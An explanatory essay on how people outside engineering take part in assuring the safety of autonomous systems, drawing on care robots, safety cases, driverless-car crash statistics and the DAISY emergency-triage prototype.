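# Stakeholder participation in assuring the safety of autonomous systems

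## What assuring an autonomous system involves

Assurance uses argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated context. An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without direct human control for at least part of its task, such as a driverless car, an inspection drone or a care robot. Engineers do most of the work of assuring these systems, and regulators check it. Participation means that other people also take part, whether the developer only consults them or gives them a share in the decision. They may include people who will live with a care robot or cross the road in front of a driverless car, as well as lawyers, ethicists, care workers and firefighters.

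Some machines can run unattended without much difficulty. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London, where physical controls keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. It says such systems have good safety records. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* use "autonomous" rather than "automatic" when the environment is open, there are very many possible decisions, and the situation or the right response to it is considerably uncertain. By that test, a driverless car on public roads is autonomous, while a driverless train on a closed track is closer to automatic.

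McDermid and colleagues break the operation of an autonomous system into a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. For example, a care robot's camera records an image, its software detects that a person is walking towards the cooker, its planner picks a route and its wheels turn. The cycle matters for safety because it separates two kinds of failure, each of which needs its own analysis. The robot may have a false picture of the room, or it may have an accurate picture and still choose a bad action.

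### Losses and hazards

The example from here on is TIAGo, a mobile robot from PAL Robotics that can talk and handle objects. The University of York's *Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI)* project adapts it to help people with mild cognitive and motor impairments in their own homes. A large dementia-care provider helped define the project's demonstration.

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as an injury or the wrongful denial of a service. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. For example, a robot standing still across a dark kitchen doorway is a hazard even if nobody has been hurt, because someone unsteady on their feet could hurry through and trip over it.

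As the doorway example shows, hazards can arise even when no part is broken. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses a robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. Clinicians and patient representatives worked with roboticists to map the procedure, and many of the hazards identified came from bad timing, premature actions and misreadings of the system's state. Hazards also change with the setting. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot would present different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory.

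An autonomous system can also cause losses other than injury. For example, a robot's spoken reminder to take a tablet could disclose an illness to a visitor. *EHAZOP* (2024) therefore adapts HAZOP, an established method for finding safety hazards, to the ethical hazards of an assistive robot. Safety itself covers more than collisions. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) reports what care staff, residents and others wanted from a robot that guides people to a therapy room. Residents did not mind the robot overtaking them, provided it did not push them aside. The robot also had to seem to know where it was going. Sensors can measure the clearance between robot and resident, but somebody has to ask residents whether the robot inspires confidence.

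### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether those were the right requirements. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* says that verification proves compliance with each "shall" statement in the specification, while validation shows that the product does its intended job in its intended environment and meets the expectations of customers and other stakeholders.

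Suppose a specification requires a robot to stay at least half a metre from any person while moving. An engineer can verify this by running the robot past people a thousand times and measuring the gap. If the robot passes every time, verification has succeeded, but the requirement may still be wrong. Half a metre could be too close for a person who startles easily, or too far for one who needs to take a cup from the robot's hand, and more runs on the same test track will not reveal this. NASA advises engineers to keep asking whether they are building the right product for users and other stakeholders, especially in the earliest phases, when changing direction might still be cheap.

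### A small assurance case for a care robot

An assurance case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence about a system, and engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted it after their own disasters. The thinking was that a regulator should set the goal and leave the operator, who knows the plant best, to show how it meets that goal.

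The same approach now applies to driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written before the rules were adopted, explains that the manufacturer must document claims, arguments and supporting evidence for an authority or designated assessor to review.

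Safety cases are widely used, but their effectiveness is uncertain. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that they work as a way of regulating, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft also highlighted the danger that safety cases can become mere paperwork.

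*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the top of such a case. The template starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, then divides it into one claim about operation inside the context the designers defined and another about operation outside it. A much simplified case for a robot like TIAGo might look like this.

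| Part of the case | What an engineer can test | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the robot is sufficiently safe to help its user prepare meals at home | Nothing directly; the claim stands on the parts below | What "sufficiently safe" means |
| Context: one user with mild cognitive and motor impairments, one robot, a mapped home | Whether a given home fits the description | Whether the description leaves out something that matters in daily life |
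| Sub-claim 1: inside this context, the design sufficiently mitigates every hazardous scenario. Evidence: hazard analysis, mathematical checks of the robot's plans, simulation, trials in a home-like setting | How often the robot completes its task, how close it comes to people, whether it stops in time | Whether the list of hazards is complete enough, and whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
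| Sub-claim 2: the robot stays sufficiently safe outside this context. Evidence: trials with a second person, a pet or a blocked exit | Whether the robot notices the change, and how quickly it pauses | Whether pausing is the safe thing to do for the person it was helping |

Some of the evidence for the first sub-claim already exists. *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots* (Stefanakos, 2026) describes a planner that treats the home as a network of places and the paths between them. Each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get along it successfully. The planner searches for the shortest route and for the safest, defined as the route with the highest probability of success. Suppose the direct route to the kitchen has two stretches, each with a 95% chance of success, and a longer detour has three, each with a 99% chance. If the stretches are independent,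 the direct route succeeds with probability 0.95², or about 0.90, and the detour with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97, so the detour is safer. A technique called probabilistic model checking then calculates, before the robot sets off, how likely the whole mission is to succeed.

The team also tested the planner in simulations and on a real TIAGo robot in a home-like setting, varying how predictable the human's movements were. As uncertainty grew, the robot chose longer but safer routes. When it found no safe route, it could wait or ask the person to move.

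This evidence is useful but limited. The calculation is only as good as the probabilities that go into it. Success on a route is also not quite the same as safety, since a robot may fail a trip only by waiting in the hall, or complete one but frighten somebody on the way. On the second sub-claim, Stefanakos leaves scenes with several people and several robots to future work, so a case for an ordinary family home would need new trials. Pausing could also leave the person worse off than if the robot had squeezed past, for example if it stops halfway to the kitchen while a pan is on the heat.

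The top claim requires the largest judgement. Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists, and they explain why writing one is hard. People may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous machine than from a comparable one under human control. Autonomy also brings new risks that someone must weigh against its benefits, and it raises ethical and legal questions. Their guidance takes the answers as an input, in the form of acceptance criteria set elsewhere. That seems a reasonable division of labour, but an engineer who follows the whole method still depends on a decision that none of its tests can supply.

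### What autonomy changes

Much of the above also applies to ordinary machines such as lifts, but autonomy makes each part of the case harder to build. Engineers can hope to list what might happen in a closed setting, but in a home, as Stefanakos notes, furniture moves and people turn up in unexpected places. McDermid and colleagues think hazards in such settings can realistically be identified only scenario by scenario, which leaves open whether the scenarios are sufficient. The goals given to the system are also incomplete. A person told to drive from York to London fills in the details on the way, and a machine needs some substitute for that understanding.

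Many autonomous systems also rely on machine learning, in which a program learns a skill from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This makes verification awkward because nobody has defined the objective directly, so there may be no precise "shall" statement to check the system against. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists in robotics and formal methods, gives two examples of properties that are hard even to define: avoiding collisions with pedestrians, and being polite and letting people pass when that is culturally appropriate.

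An assurance case that was sound at release can later stop being valid. A software update can alter the behaviour that the original tests measured, and the world can change even if the software doesn't. Farrell and colleagues warn that operation outside the original assumptions can invalidate earlier verification and validation results, and that developers may have to revisit the properties they check as laws and social attitudes shift. The new UN regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report on performance once vehicles are on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, by contrast, covers only the assurance work that developers do before deployment.

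Finally, there may be no operator to handle the exceptions. Habli and colleagues observe that partial automation has until now relied on human oversight as a central protection. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies discussed inspection robots with researchers and industry. The participants noted that human operators can often cope better with surprises such as trespassers on a railway, and that a safety case for an autonomous robot must explain how the robot deals with failures alone. They also wanted evidence that operators can step in when needed. These two demands are hard to satisfy together, and a nominal human supervisor does not easily solve the problem. McDermid and colleagues think that shared control of a car may be riskier than full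 automation, because people supervise machines poorly and handovers are difficult. Removing the operator also creates gaps in meaning, responsibility and liability that better sensors will not close.

### Who counts as a stakeholder

A stakeholder is anyone who builds, uses, oversees or is affected by a system. Direct stakeholders build, run or use it. Indirect stakeholders do none of these things, but are affected by the system or act on behalf of people who are. For the care robot, the manufacturer and the person who asks it for a cup are direct stakeholders, while a neighbour who drops in and a charity that speaks for people with dementia are indirect. The distinction is not always clear. Farrell and colleagues count the occupants of a household as direct stakeholders, though a child who lives there may never give the robot an instruction.

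Non-technical stakeholders contribute something other than engineering expertise, and they may be direct or indirect stakeholders. The term does not describe their level of skill. Four people wrote the rules for the ALMI robot's social and ethical conduct, according to the University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*. Two came from computer science and engineering, and two from moral psychology, one of whom also had expertise in law. None was listed as having expertise in care work or life with an impairment, so a project can include non-technical stakeholders and still lack the people who will use the machine.

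### Where people outside engineering can enter

The structure of the safety case leaves room for other people at five points:

- Naming harms. Residents, relatives and care workers can tell the engineers which outcomes count as losses, and which habits of the household might turn a hazard into one.
- Writing requirements. A lawyer or psychologist can help put a norm into words precise enough to check, and users can say whether half a metre is the right distance.
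- Setting the acceptable level of risk. Somebody has to supply the definition of "sufficiently safe", whether that is a legislature, a regulator or a group of citizens whom the regulator consults.
- Challenging the argument. Outsiders can dispute the stated context, point to a missing hazard or question the evidence, before release and again after an update.
- Drafting recommendations. Workshops, standards committees and expert panels write the guidance that developers and assessors use when they prepare or review the next case.

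## Why engineering evidence alone does not settle whether a system is safe

The case for bringing people from outside engineering into assurance has four steps:

1. To call a system safe enough to use, somebody needs a specification of what it should do, a level of risk that counts as acceptable, and a person or organisation that will answer for any harm.
2. Engineering methods supply none of these completely.
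3. Engineers have no special right to fill in the missing parts on their own.
4. So other people must contribute.

The argument fails without step 3, because an engineering team could pick a threshold for acceptable risk by itself. But that threshold determines how much danger other people will live with, and expertise in robotics gives nobody special authority over that.

Step 1 also needs care, because a robot could be very unlikely to hurt anyone even if nobody would answer for it. Answerability affects whether it is fair to put the robot in someone's home, not how dangerous the robot is. The argument is therefore about whether to accept a system, and anyone who only wants to estimate the injury rate can ignore it.

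*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) works the argument out in detail. Its six authors came from the car-parts supplier Bosch, a hospital in Bradford, and university departments of computer science, law and philosophy. The paper describes a semantic gap, a responsibility gap and a liability gap. It traces all three to the complexity and unpredictability of both the system and its surroundings, and to people handing over more and more decisions.

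### The semantic gap

The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what its written specification covers. Burton and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane on a road with a solid center line. Crossing the line breaks a traffic law, but other drivers may expect the car to cross, and one may hit it from behind if it stops. The designers have to decide in advance what the car should do, and they can't determine from track tests how much law-breaking is acceptable.

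A team that uses machine learning does not have to write every rule, but it has no precise requirement to check the result against. A learned model's outputs can also be erratic. It might put the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame, then at 26% in the next, with a road sign at 67%, even though the two frames look the same to a human.

The paper's medical example is the AI Clinician, a program that advises on treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, then recommends doses of fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. It works only from the electronic record and ignores the patient's history. A doctor at the bedside might see that a patient already has too much fluid while the program recommends more. The program was intended to cure the patient but specified to move the patient towards states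 with higher scores.

The program is also hard to test. The ideal trial would compare patients treated on its advice with patients given standard treatment, but bad advice could seriously harm patients. The developers instead used past records to estimate how well the advice would have done. This required modelling doctors as if they, like the program, looked only at the patient's present state. In practice, the bedside nurse controls the fluids and has some authority over them, so a specification that left out nurses would misdescribe the treatment.

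Engineers can narrow the semantic gap without outside help by keeping a car to mapped streets, adding a second kind of sensor, or leaving the final decision to a human. But the car can then go to fewer places, the extra sensor costs money, and a busy doctor may come to accept the program's advice without checking it.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) also recommend causal models, which represent how features of the environment and the system cause particular outcomes. These models help engineers judge more rigorously whether a set of safety requirements is complete and consistent. Burton and colleagues still expect some uncertainty to remain because of the complexity involved, and they want developers to keep revisiting the safety argument and to be open about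 how strong it is.

This is good support for step 2 because it comes from people trying to close the gaps through engineering. It is weaker support for step 4 because engineers could do all of the revisiting themselves. The case for involving others depends on who should decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

### The responsibility and liability gaps

The responsibility gap concerns moral blame. Burton and colleagues use two conditions that go back to Aristotle. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over the action and relevant knowledge of its likely effects. A driver who runs a red light normally meets both conditions. The designers of a driverless car do not make its driving decisions, and they may be unable to foresee a bad one or explain it afterwards.

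The company arguably deserves blame for choosing to release a machine it could not fully predict. The paper allows for this, because it says that negligent ignorance is no excuse. Such blame makes the gap smaller but doesn't remove it, because a company may do everything that anyone could reasonably ask and somebody may still get hurt.

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *What's my role?* (2024) describes how a human operator can become a "liability sink", blamed for outputs that they did not create and may not understand. A care worker who nominally supervises six robots would be in this position. Regulators increasingly require safety engineers to show that they use AI responsibly, but *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter, Fearnley et al., 2025) argues that safety engineering lacks the concepts and methods to do this.

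To narrow the gap, Burton and colleagues propose reflective equilibrium, a method they take mainly from the philosopher John Rawls. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles, and revise either until the two fit. In a car project, a mixed team would work through borderline scenarios from simulation, such as exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle. Its members would need to understand the technology, know what city driving is like, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The team could also include lawyers. Burton and colleagues want representatives from "as many relevant stakeholder groups as possible" to take part in the later decision on whether to accept the safety case.

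The paper describes its proposals as largely aspirational and leaves testing them on real cases to future work. A group using the method can also reach a perfectly coherent view that is still unfair to someone who was not included, so the result depends heavily on who takes part.

The liability gap concerns compensation for harm. Suppose a care agency's employee carelessly knocks a client over. Under English law, the client can claim compensation from both the employee and the agency, without having to prove that the agency did anything wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If the agency uses a robot instead and the robot knocks the client over, the agency has nothing to be vicariously liable for, because a robot is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The client would have to show that the agency itself was careless, perhaps in how it chose or maintained the robot,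 and it probably wasn't careless if it followed the manufacturer's instructions.

A claim against the manufacturer is possible but difficult. The client may have to show that the defect existed when the robot left the factory, which is hard if the robot has kept learning since. So the loss may stay with the injured person. Burton and colleagues point out that this also gives employers a reason to replace people with machines, even where the machines are more dangerous. They suggest a statute that would treat the machine as a person solely to make its user liable.

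The law has partly filled this gap. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes insurers pay victims of automated vehicle accidents in Britain, but it does not cover care robots. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on accidental harm from AI. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the statement concludes that a National Health Service trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool bought from another company, even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but it suggests that hospital patients may be better protected than the 2019 paper implied.

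Testing could not have produced either of these changes, but Parliament made the first without putting pedestrians on any design team. The liability gap is a good reason to involve lawyers and legislators, but a much weaker reason to involve users in design.

### What a mileage record can establish

The level of acceptable risk looks like the part where engineers should need the least help, because injuries and miles can both be counted.

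Suppose a fleet of driverless cars would cause deaths at a steady rate of r per mile, with each mile independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. If that chance is only 5% and the fleet nevertheless has a clean record, its true rate is probably lower than r. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

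n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, put the American death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a lower rate, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (2.996 divided by the death rate per mile). Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

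That is the best case, in which no one dies during the test. If one person dies, the same reasoning requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would need about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate its death rate to within 20% rather than just show that it is below the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is lower.

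The formula assumes that every mile is a sample from the same process, which is no longer true if the software is updated partway through or the cars move to a snowy city. Small fleets also take longer to collect enough data. Suppose people would tolerate at most one serious fall per 10,000 days of living with a care robot. The manufacturer would need about 30,000 days without one, which would take 82 years with one robot or ten months with a hundred. Even then, the result would apply to a new buyer only if their home resembled those hundred homes.

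The formula also takes r as given. Kalra and Paddock included motorcycles in their baseline because driverless cars may affect the safety of everybody on the road. That seems sensible, but it is still a choice. Motorcyclists die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall, so leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test. The statistics also do not help decide whether the human average should be the benchmark.

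### Who bears the remaining risk

An average can also hide a transfer of risk, where a system makes one group safer and another less safe. The numbers below are invented counts of serious injuries over the same distance on the same roads, assuming perfect measurement.

| | Occupants | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| System A | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| System B | 35 | 15 | 50 |

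In total, System A seriously injures ten fewer people than System B and sixty fewer than human drivers. But it injures five more pedestrians than human drivers do, an increase of about 17%. A car that avoided collisions by swerving onto the pavement might produce a pattern like this. System B halves the injuries in both groups compared with human drivers.

Somebody who wants the fewest injuries will choose A, while somebody who thinks that no group should end up worse off than today will choose B. If an injury to a pedestrian counts w times as much as an injury to an occupant, the weighted total is 5 + 35w for A and 35 + 15w for B, so B is better whenever w is more than 1.5. There are reasons to set w above 1, since the occupant chose the ride and benefits from it, while the pedestrian may have had no say. A good reason to set it at exactly 1 is that a broken leg hurts a pedestrian and an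 occupant equally.

More test miles would make the numbers in the table more precise, but they would not show what the weight w should be. A researcher could survey people about the weight they prefer, but then the answer would come from the public, and the researcher would still have to decide whether to ask passengers, pedestrians or both.

Unless engineers report injuries by group, nobody will notice the transfer. They can also look for a third design that protects occupants as well as A does and pedestrians as well as B does. If they find one, there is no need to choose between A and B.

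### Whether a good record is enough

This may have happened with driverless taxis. The American company Waymo publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* covered an earlier, smaller reduction of 85% in serious-injury crashes, over the first 56.7 million miles, to January 2025.

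Waymo has an interest in these figures, but independent researchers have found large reductions too. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied crashes between 2021 and 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher.

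One can argue that the measured safety record is enough. If a system injures far fewer people in every group, it passes under almost any threshold and any set of weights, leaving a panel of stakeholders nothing to decide. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that these technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by a single viral video. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he also complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

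This argument is strong, and it seems correct on the narrow question of whether Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers in the cities where they operate. However, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes in the American federal data involved an empty car, with no occupants to injure. This accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash causes an injury. But Jang studied only the outcomes of crashes, not how often they occur. Waymo also points out that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Empty cars probably make Waymo's record look somewhat better, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

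The record still falls short of settling whether the system is safe enough, for several reasons.

- It came after the decision. Somebody had to allow the first driverless miles before there was any record of driverless miles to judge by.
- It is about the past. Waymo pools the miles from successive software releases, its comparison leaves out freeways, and its current cities get no appreciable snow.
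- It covers only some losses. The comparison counts crashes in which something touches the Waymo car. A stationary taxi that held up an ambulance without anybody touching it would not appear.
- It does not yet settle deaths. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and does not report deaths separately. It is tempting to set its 271 million miles against the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but that calculation requires miles without a death, and uses a national baseline that includes freeways.
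- Only Waymo has one. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the other companies, because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before the cars go out, and that its crash data is not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety. The crash record then serves as a check on that process.

People can also agree on the figures and disagree about the standard. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the 68% reduction but calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Adkins, by contrast, thinks people ask too much of driverless cars. Data from another hundred million miles would not resolve this disagreement. The human average is also not the only possible comparison. Waymo has tested its software in simulation against a model of a driver who is sober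 and always watching the road, and who is therefore harder to outperform than the actual population of drivers.

Even counting crashes involves some judgement. The IIHS researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads and decided that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. They judged a crash unlikely to be reported if, for example, somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Their decisions look fair, and the effect is far too large for a few borderline cases to reverse. With a smaller effect, or a less common kind of machine, such decisions could determine the result.

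### Whether complying with the law is enough

Another reply is that society has already made these judgements through laws and standards, so an engineer who complies with both need not consult anybody else. This argument has some merit. An elected parliament has a better claim to set a level of risk for the whole country than a dozen volunteers convened by a developer. It would also be odd for every company to hold its own debate about how to value an injury to a pedestrian.

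But anyone who replies this way largely accepts the argument's conclusion. If the law reflects society's judgement, then people other than engineers made that judgement at an earlier stage. The dispute is then about at which stage they should take part. It also matters who was present when the committee wrote the standard.

Complying with the rules also leaves much about a system's safety unsettled. The main international standard for electrical and electronic safety in cars, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. It does not cover a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign while all its parts are working. When Burton and colleagues wrote, the work to cover such cases still concentrated on driver assistance. The United Nations rules of June 2026 go further, but they require a safety case, which leaves part of the judgement to the manufacturer and the authority that reviews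 the case.

Laws often state the required level of safety in words that need interpreting. Britain's standard for self-driving vehicles, for instance, refers to a careful and competent human driver. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a product is defective if its safety is not what "persons generally are entitled to expect", but this definition does not tell an engineer what level of safety that is. Official standards would normally provide that detail, and meeting them is usually good evidence that a manufacturer was not careless. In 2019, Burton and colleagues found that no such standards were yet available for autonomous systems.

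Even after a regulator approves a product, a court may award damages to someone it injures. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) predicted that legislation, the courts or both would set the safety standard for driverless cars. If the courts set it, manufacturers will learn part of it only after people have been hurt.

### Better machine learning and wider participation

People who discuss this subject often claim both that better machine learning is not enough to assure safety and that engineers alone are not enough. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

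The classifier that labels someone a pedestrian in one frame and a road sign in the next is evidence that machine learning is not enough. But the remedy could be entirely technical. The developer could add radar, slow the car down whenever the classification is unstable, or keep it off crowded streets. If these measures worked, the example would give no reason to involve anyone besides engineers.

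The solid white line is a different kind of example. Even if the car had perfect information about the obstacle's position, the distance of the oncoming traffic and the law, it would still need an instruction about whether to cross the line. Similarly, someone who knew exactly what injuries systems A and B would cause would still have to decide which to put on the road. Calls for wider participation, such as the one in the 2020 workshop report *Assured Autonomy*, need examples of this kind, because a list of machine-learning failures, however long, does not support them.

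Even systems that don't use machine learning need outside judgement. A care robot might run entirely on rules written by hand, with every line of code checked, but its programmer must still decide in advance whether it should remind someone to take a tablet while a visitor is in the room.

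## Which non-technical stakeholders take part, and how much say they have

Non-technical stakeholders differ in what they know, what they stand to lose and what authority they have. A driverless car could badly hurt a pedestrian who has no authority over its design. A regulator can keep the same car off the road without having to face that danger. A triage nurse knows things about sick people that the engineers don't, and may also lose part of her job to an automated triage system.

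| Group | What they know | What they want | Where they matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users and carers | Daily routines, abilities, what frightens or confuses people | Help without injury, embarrassment or exclusion | Requirements, trials |
| Bystanders | How people behave around a machine that nobody has explained to them | Not to carry risk for somebody else's benefit | Hazard analysis, setting acceptable risk |
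| Workers whose jobs change | How the work really gets done | Secure jobs, a bearable workload, no unfair blame | Early design, introduction into the workplace |
| Emergency services | What happens at a fire or crash | A clear and safe path to the people in trouble | Hazard analysis, monitoring in use |
| Domain professionals, such as clinicians | Good practice, and rare but dangerous cases | Good outcomes for clients, protection from liability | Requirements, validation |
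| Lawyers and ethicists | Duties, rights, how to reason about norms that conflict | Depends on who employs them | Requirements, setting acceptable risk |
| Social scientists | How to find people and question them without leading them | Sound findings | Before requirements, and in evaluation |
| Insurers | Claims records and the cost of harm | Predictable claims | Before release, after incidents |
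| Regulators | The law, and the record of similar products | Public protection within their legal remit | Approval, monitoring in use |
| Civil society bodies | Patterns across many people's complaints | Whatever their members or cause require | Challenging the argument, especially after release |

Members of the same stakeholder group can have different needs. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) warns that autonomy will affect demographic groups differently. *Considerations for emergency department virtual triage* (Nasser, Morris and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 150 patients at a Canadian hospital. About 85% would consider letting software assess them remotely, but about 38% of those over 60 would need help to use it. A developer who consulted users only as a single group could easily miss older patients' need for help.

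Bystanders are the hardest group to recruit because they often don't know that the system affects them. For example, a robot that helps decide which patients see a doctor first also affects patients who never interact with it, since others may move ahead of them.

Workers have the longest history of organised participation. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace it mainly to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers helped unions understand new technology and bargain over it. American companies took up participatory design in the same period, but they did so to get better office products at lower cost, whether or not the participants benefited.

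Insurers have a direct reason to care about safety where the law makes them pay, as it does for automated vehicles in Britain. But their records include only harms that lead to a claim. A patient who goes home because she cannot read a robot's screen will probably not file one, and a local charity or patients' group is more likely than an insurer to hear about her.

### An example: the DAISY triage system

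DAISY is a robot-assisted system for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. The University of York's *DAISY project* page describes a prototype developed with doctors and patients from York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals, a National Health Service (NHS) trust. The patient enters symptoms on a touchscreen, and the robot then explains how to take measurements such as temperature and blood pressure. The software produces a report that suggests possible conditions, tests and simple treatments. A clinician then accepts, changes or rejects the report.

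The clinicians' contribution is easy to see, because they wrote the medical rules. Ashaolu, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Emergency Triage Support System*, give the rule for meningitis as an example. The software suggests it only when all of these hold:

- The problem is in the head or neck.
- The patient has a rash, or is sensitive to light, or has both a headache and vomiting.
- At least two measurements are abnormal, out of temperature (below 36°C or above 37.9°C), breathing (more than 20 breaths a minute) and pulse (above 90).

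Suppose a patient has a sore neck, cannot bear bright light and has a temperature of 38.5°C, but her pulse is 85 and she takes 18 breaths a minute. She has only one abnormal measurement, so the software does not suggest meningitis. If her pulse rises to 95, the software does suggest it. An engineer can check that the software applies this rule correctly, but needs a doctor to say whether 90 is the right pulse threshold.

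Some of DAISY's draft rules concern conduct rather than medicine. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), one sample rule requires the robot to examine a patient within 30 minutes unless the patient is stressed. Another forbids it from examining patients of a certain religion unless the user directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. The sample uses "X" in place of the religion's name. For a real rule, someone from that religious community would need to confirm what its members want.

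The team also interviewed nine NHS practitioners who had not built DAISY and had between one month and 22 years of experience in emergency medicine (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023, *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage*). Most liked the idea, mainly because it could save time. They wanted reasons for each suggested diagnosis, data from trials, and a choice of languages. One warned that doctors who had read DAISY's suggestion might look only for signs that confirmed it.

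The nine worried most about what the measurements leave out. One practitioner said of some patients whose numbers are all fine, "I just do not like the look of that patient". Some thought an automated system would miss signs of domestic abuse, while others thought patients might tell a robot what they would be ashamed to tell a nurse.

Members of the public took part later, when Townsend, Hodge and colleagues questioned twenty people about medical AI in the autumn of 2024 for *Cautious optimism* (2025), using DAISY as a thought experiment. Seventeen placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. Fifteen named unequal access as a significant harm, and eleven named bias. One participant could already unlock an identical twin's phone by facial recognition, and feared that a medical system might bring up the wrong twin's records and prescribe the wrong drug. Engineers could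 include this hazard in a safety assessment, but might not have thought of it without the participant's experience.

### What the DAISY team has evaluated

In the early tests, which involved no real emergencies, the team's own emergency clinician assembled 6,237 invented patient records, and its medical expert checked DAISY's reports by hand. Ashaolu and colleagues scored 16,995 of 20,790 assessments as correct, or about 82%. There were more assessments than records, presumably because one report can contain several. They attributed the errors to missing rules and different names for the same illness. To test usability, they invited twelve people, all with a background in computer science, to try the prototype.

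Those testers were unlikely to struggle with a touchscreen. Real patients made mistakes even with simple devices, according to the University of York. Hair got in the way of forehead thermometers, and people used the blood pressure monitors wrongly. These mistakes matter for safety because even perfect rules can produce a bad suggestion from a bad reading. The team found them by setting up the equipment and letting people use it.

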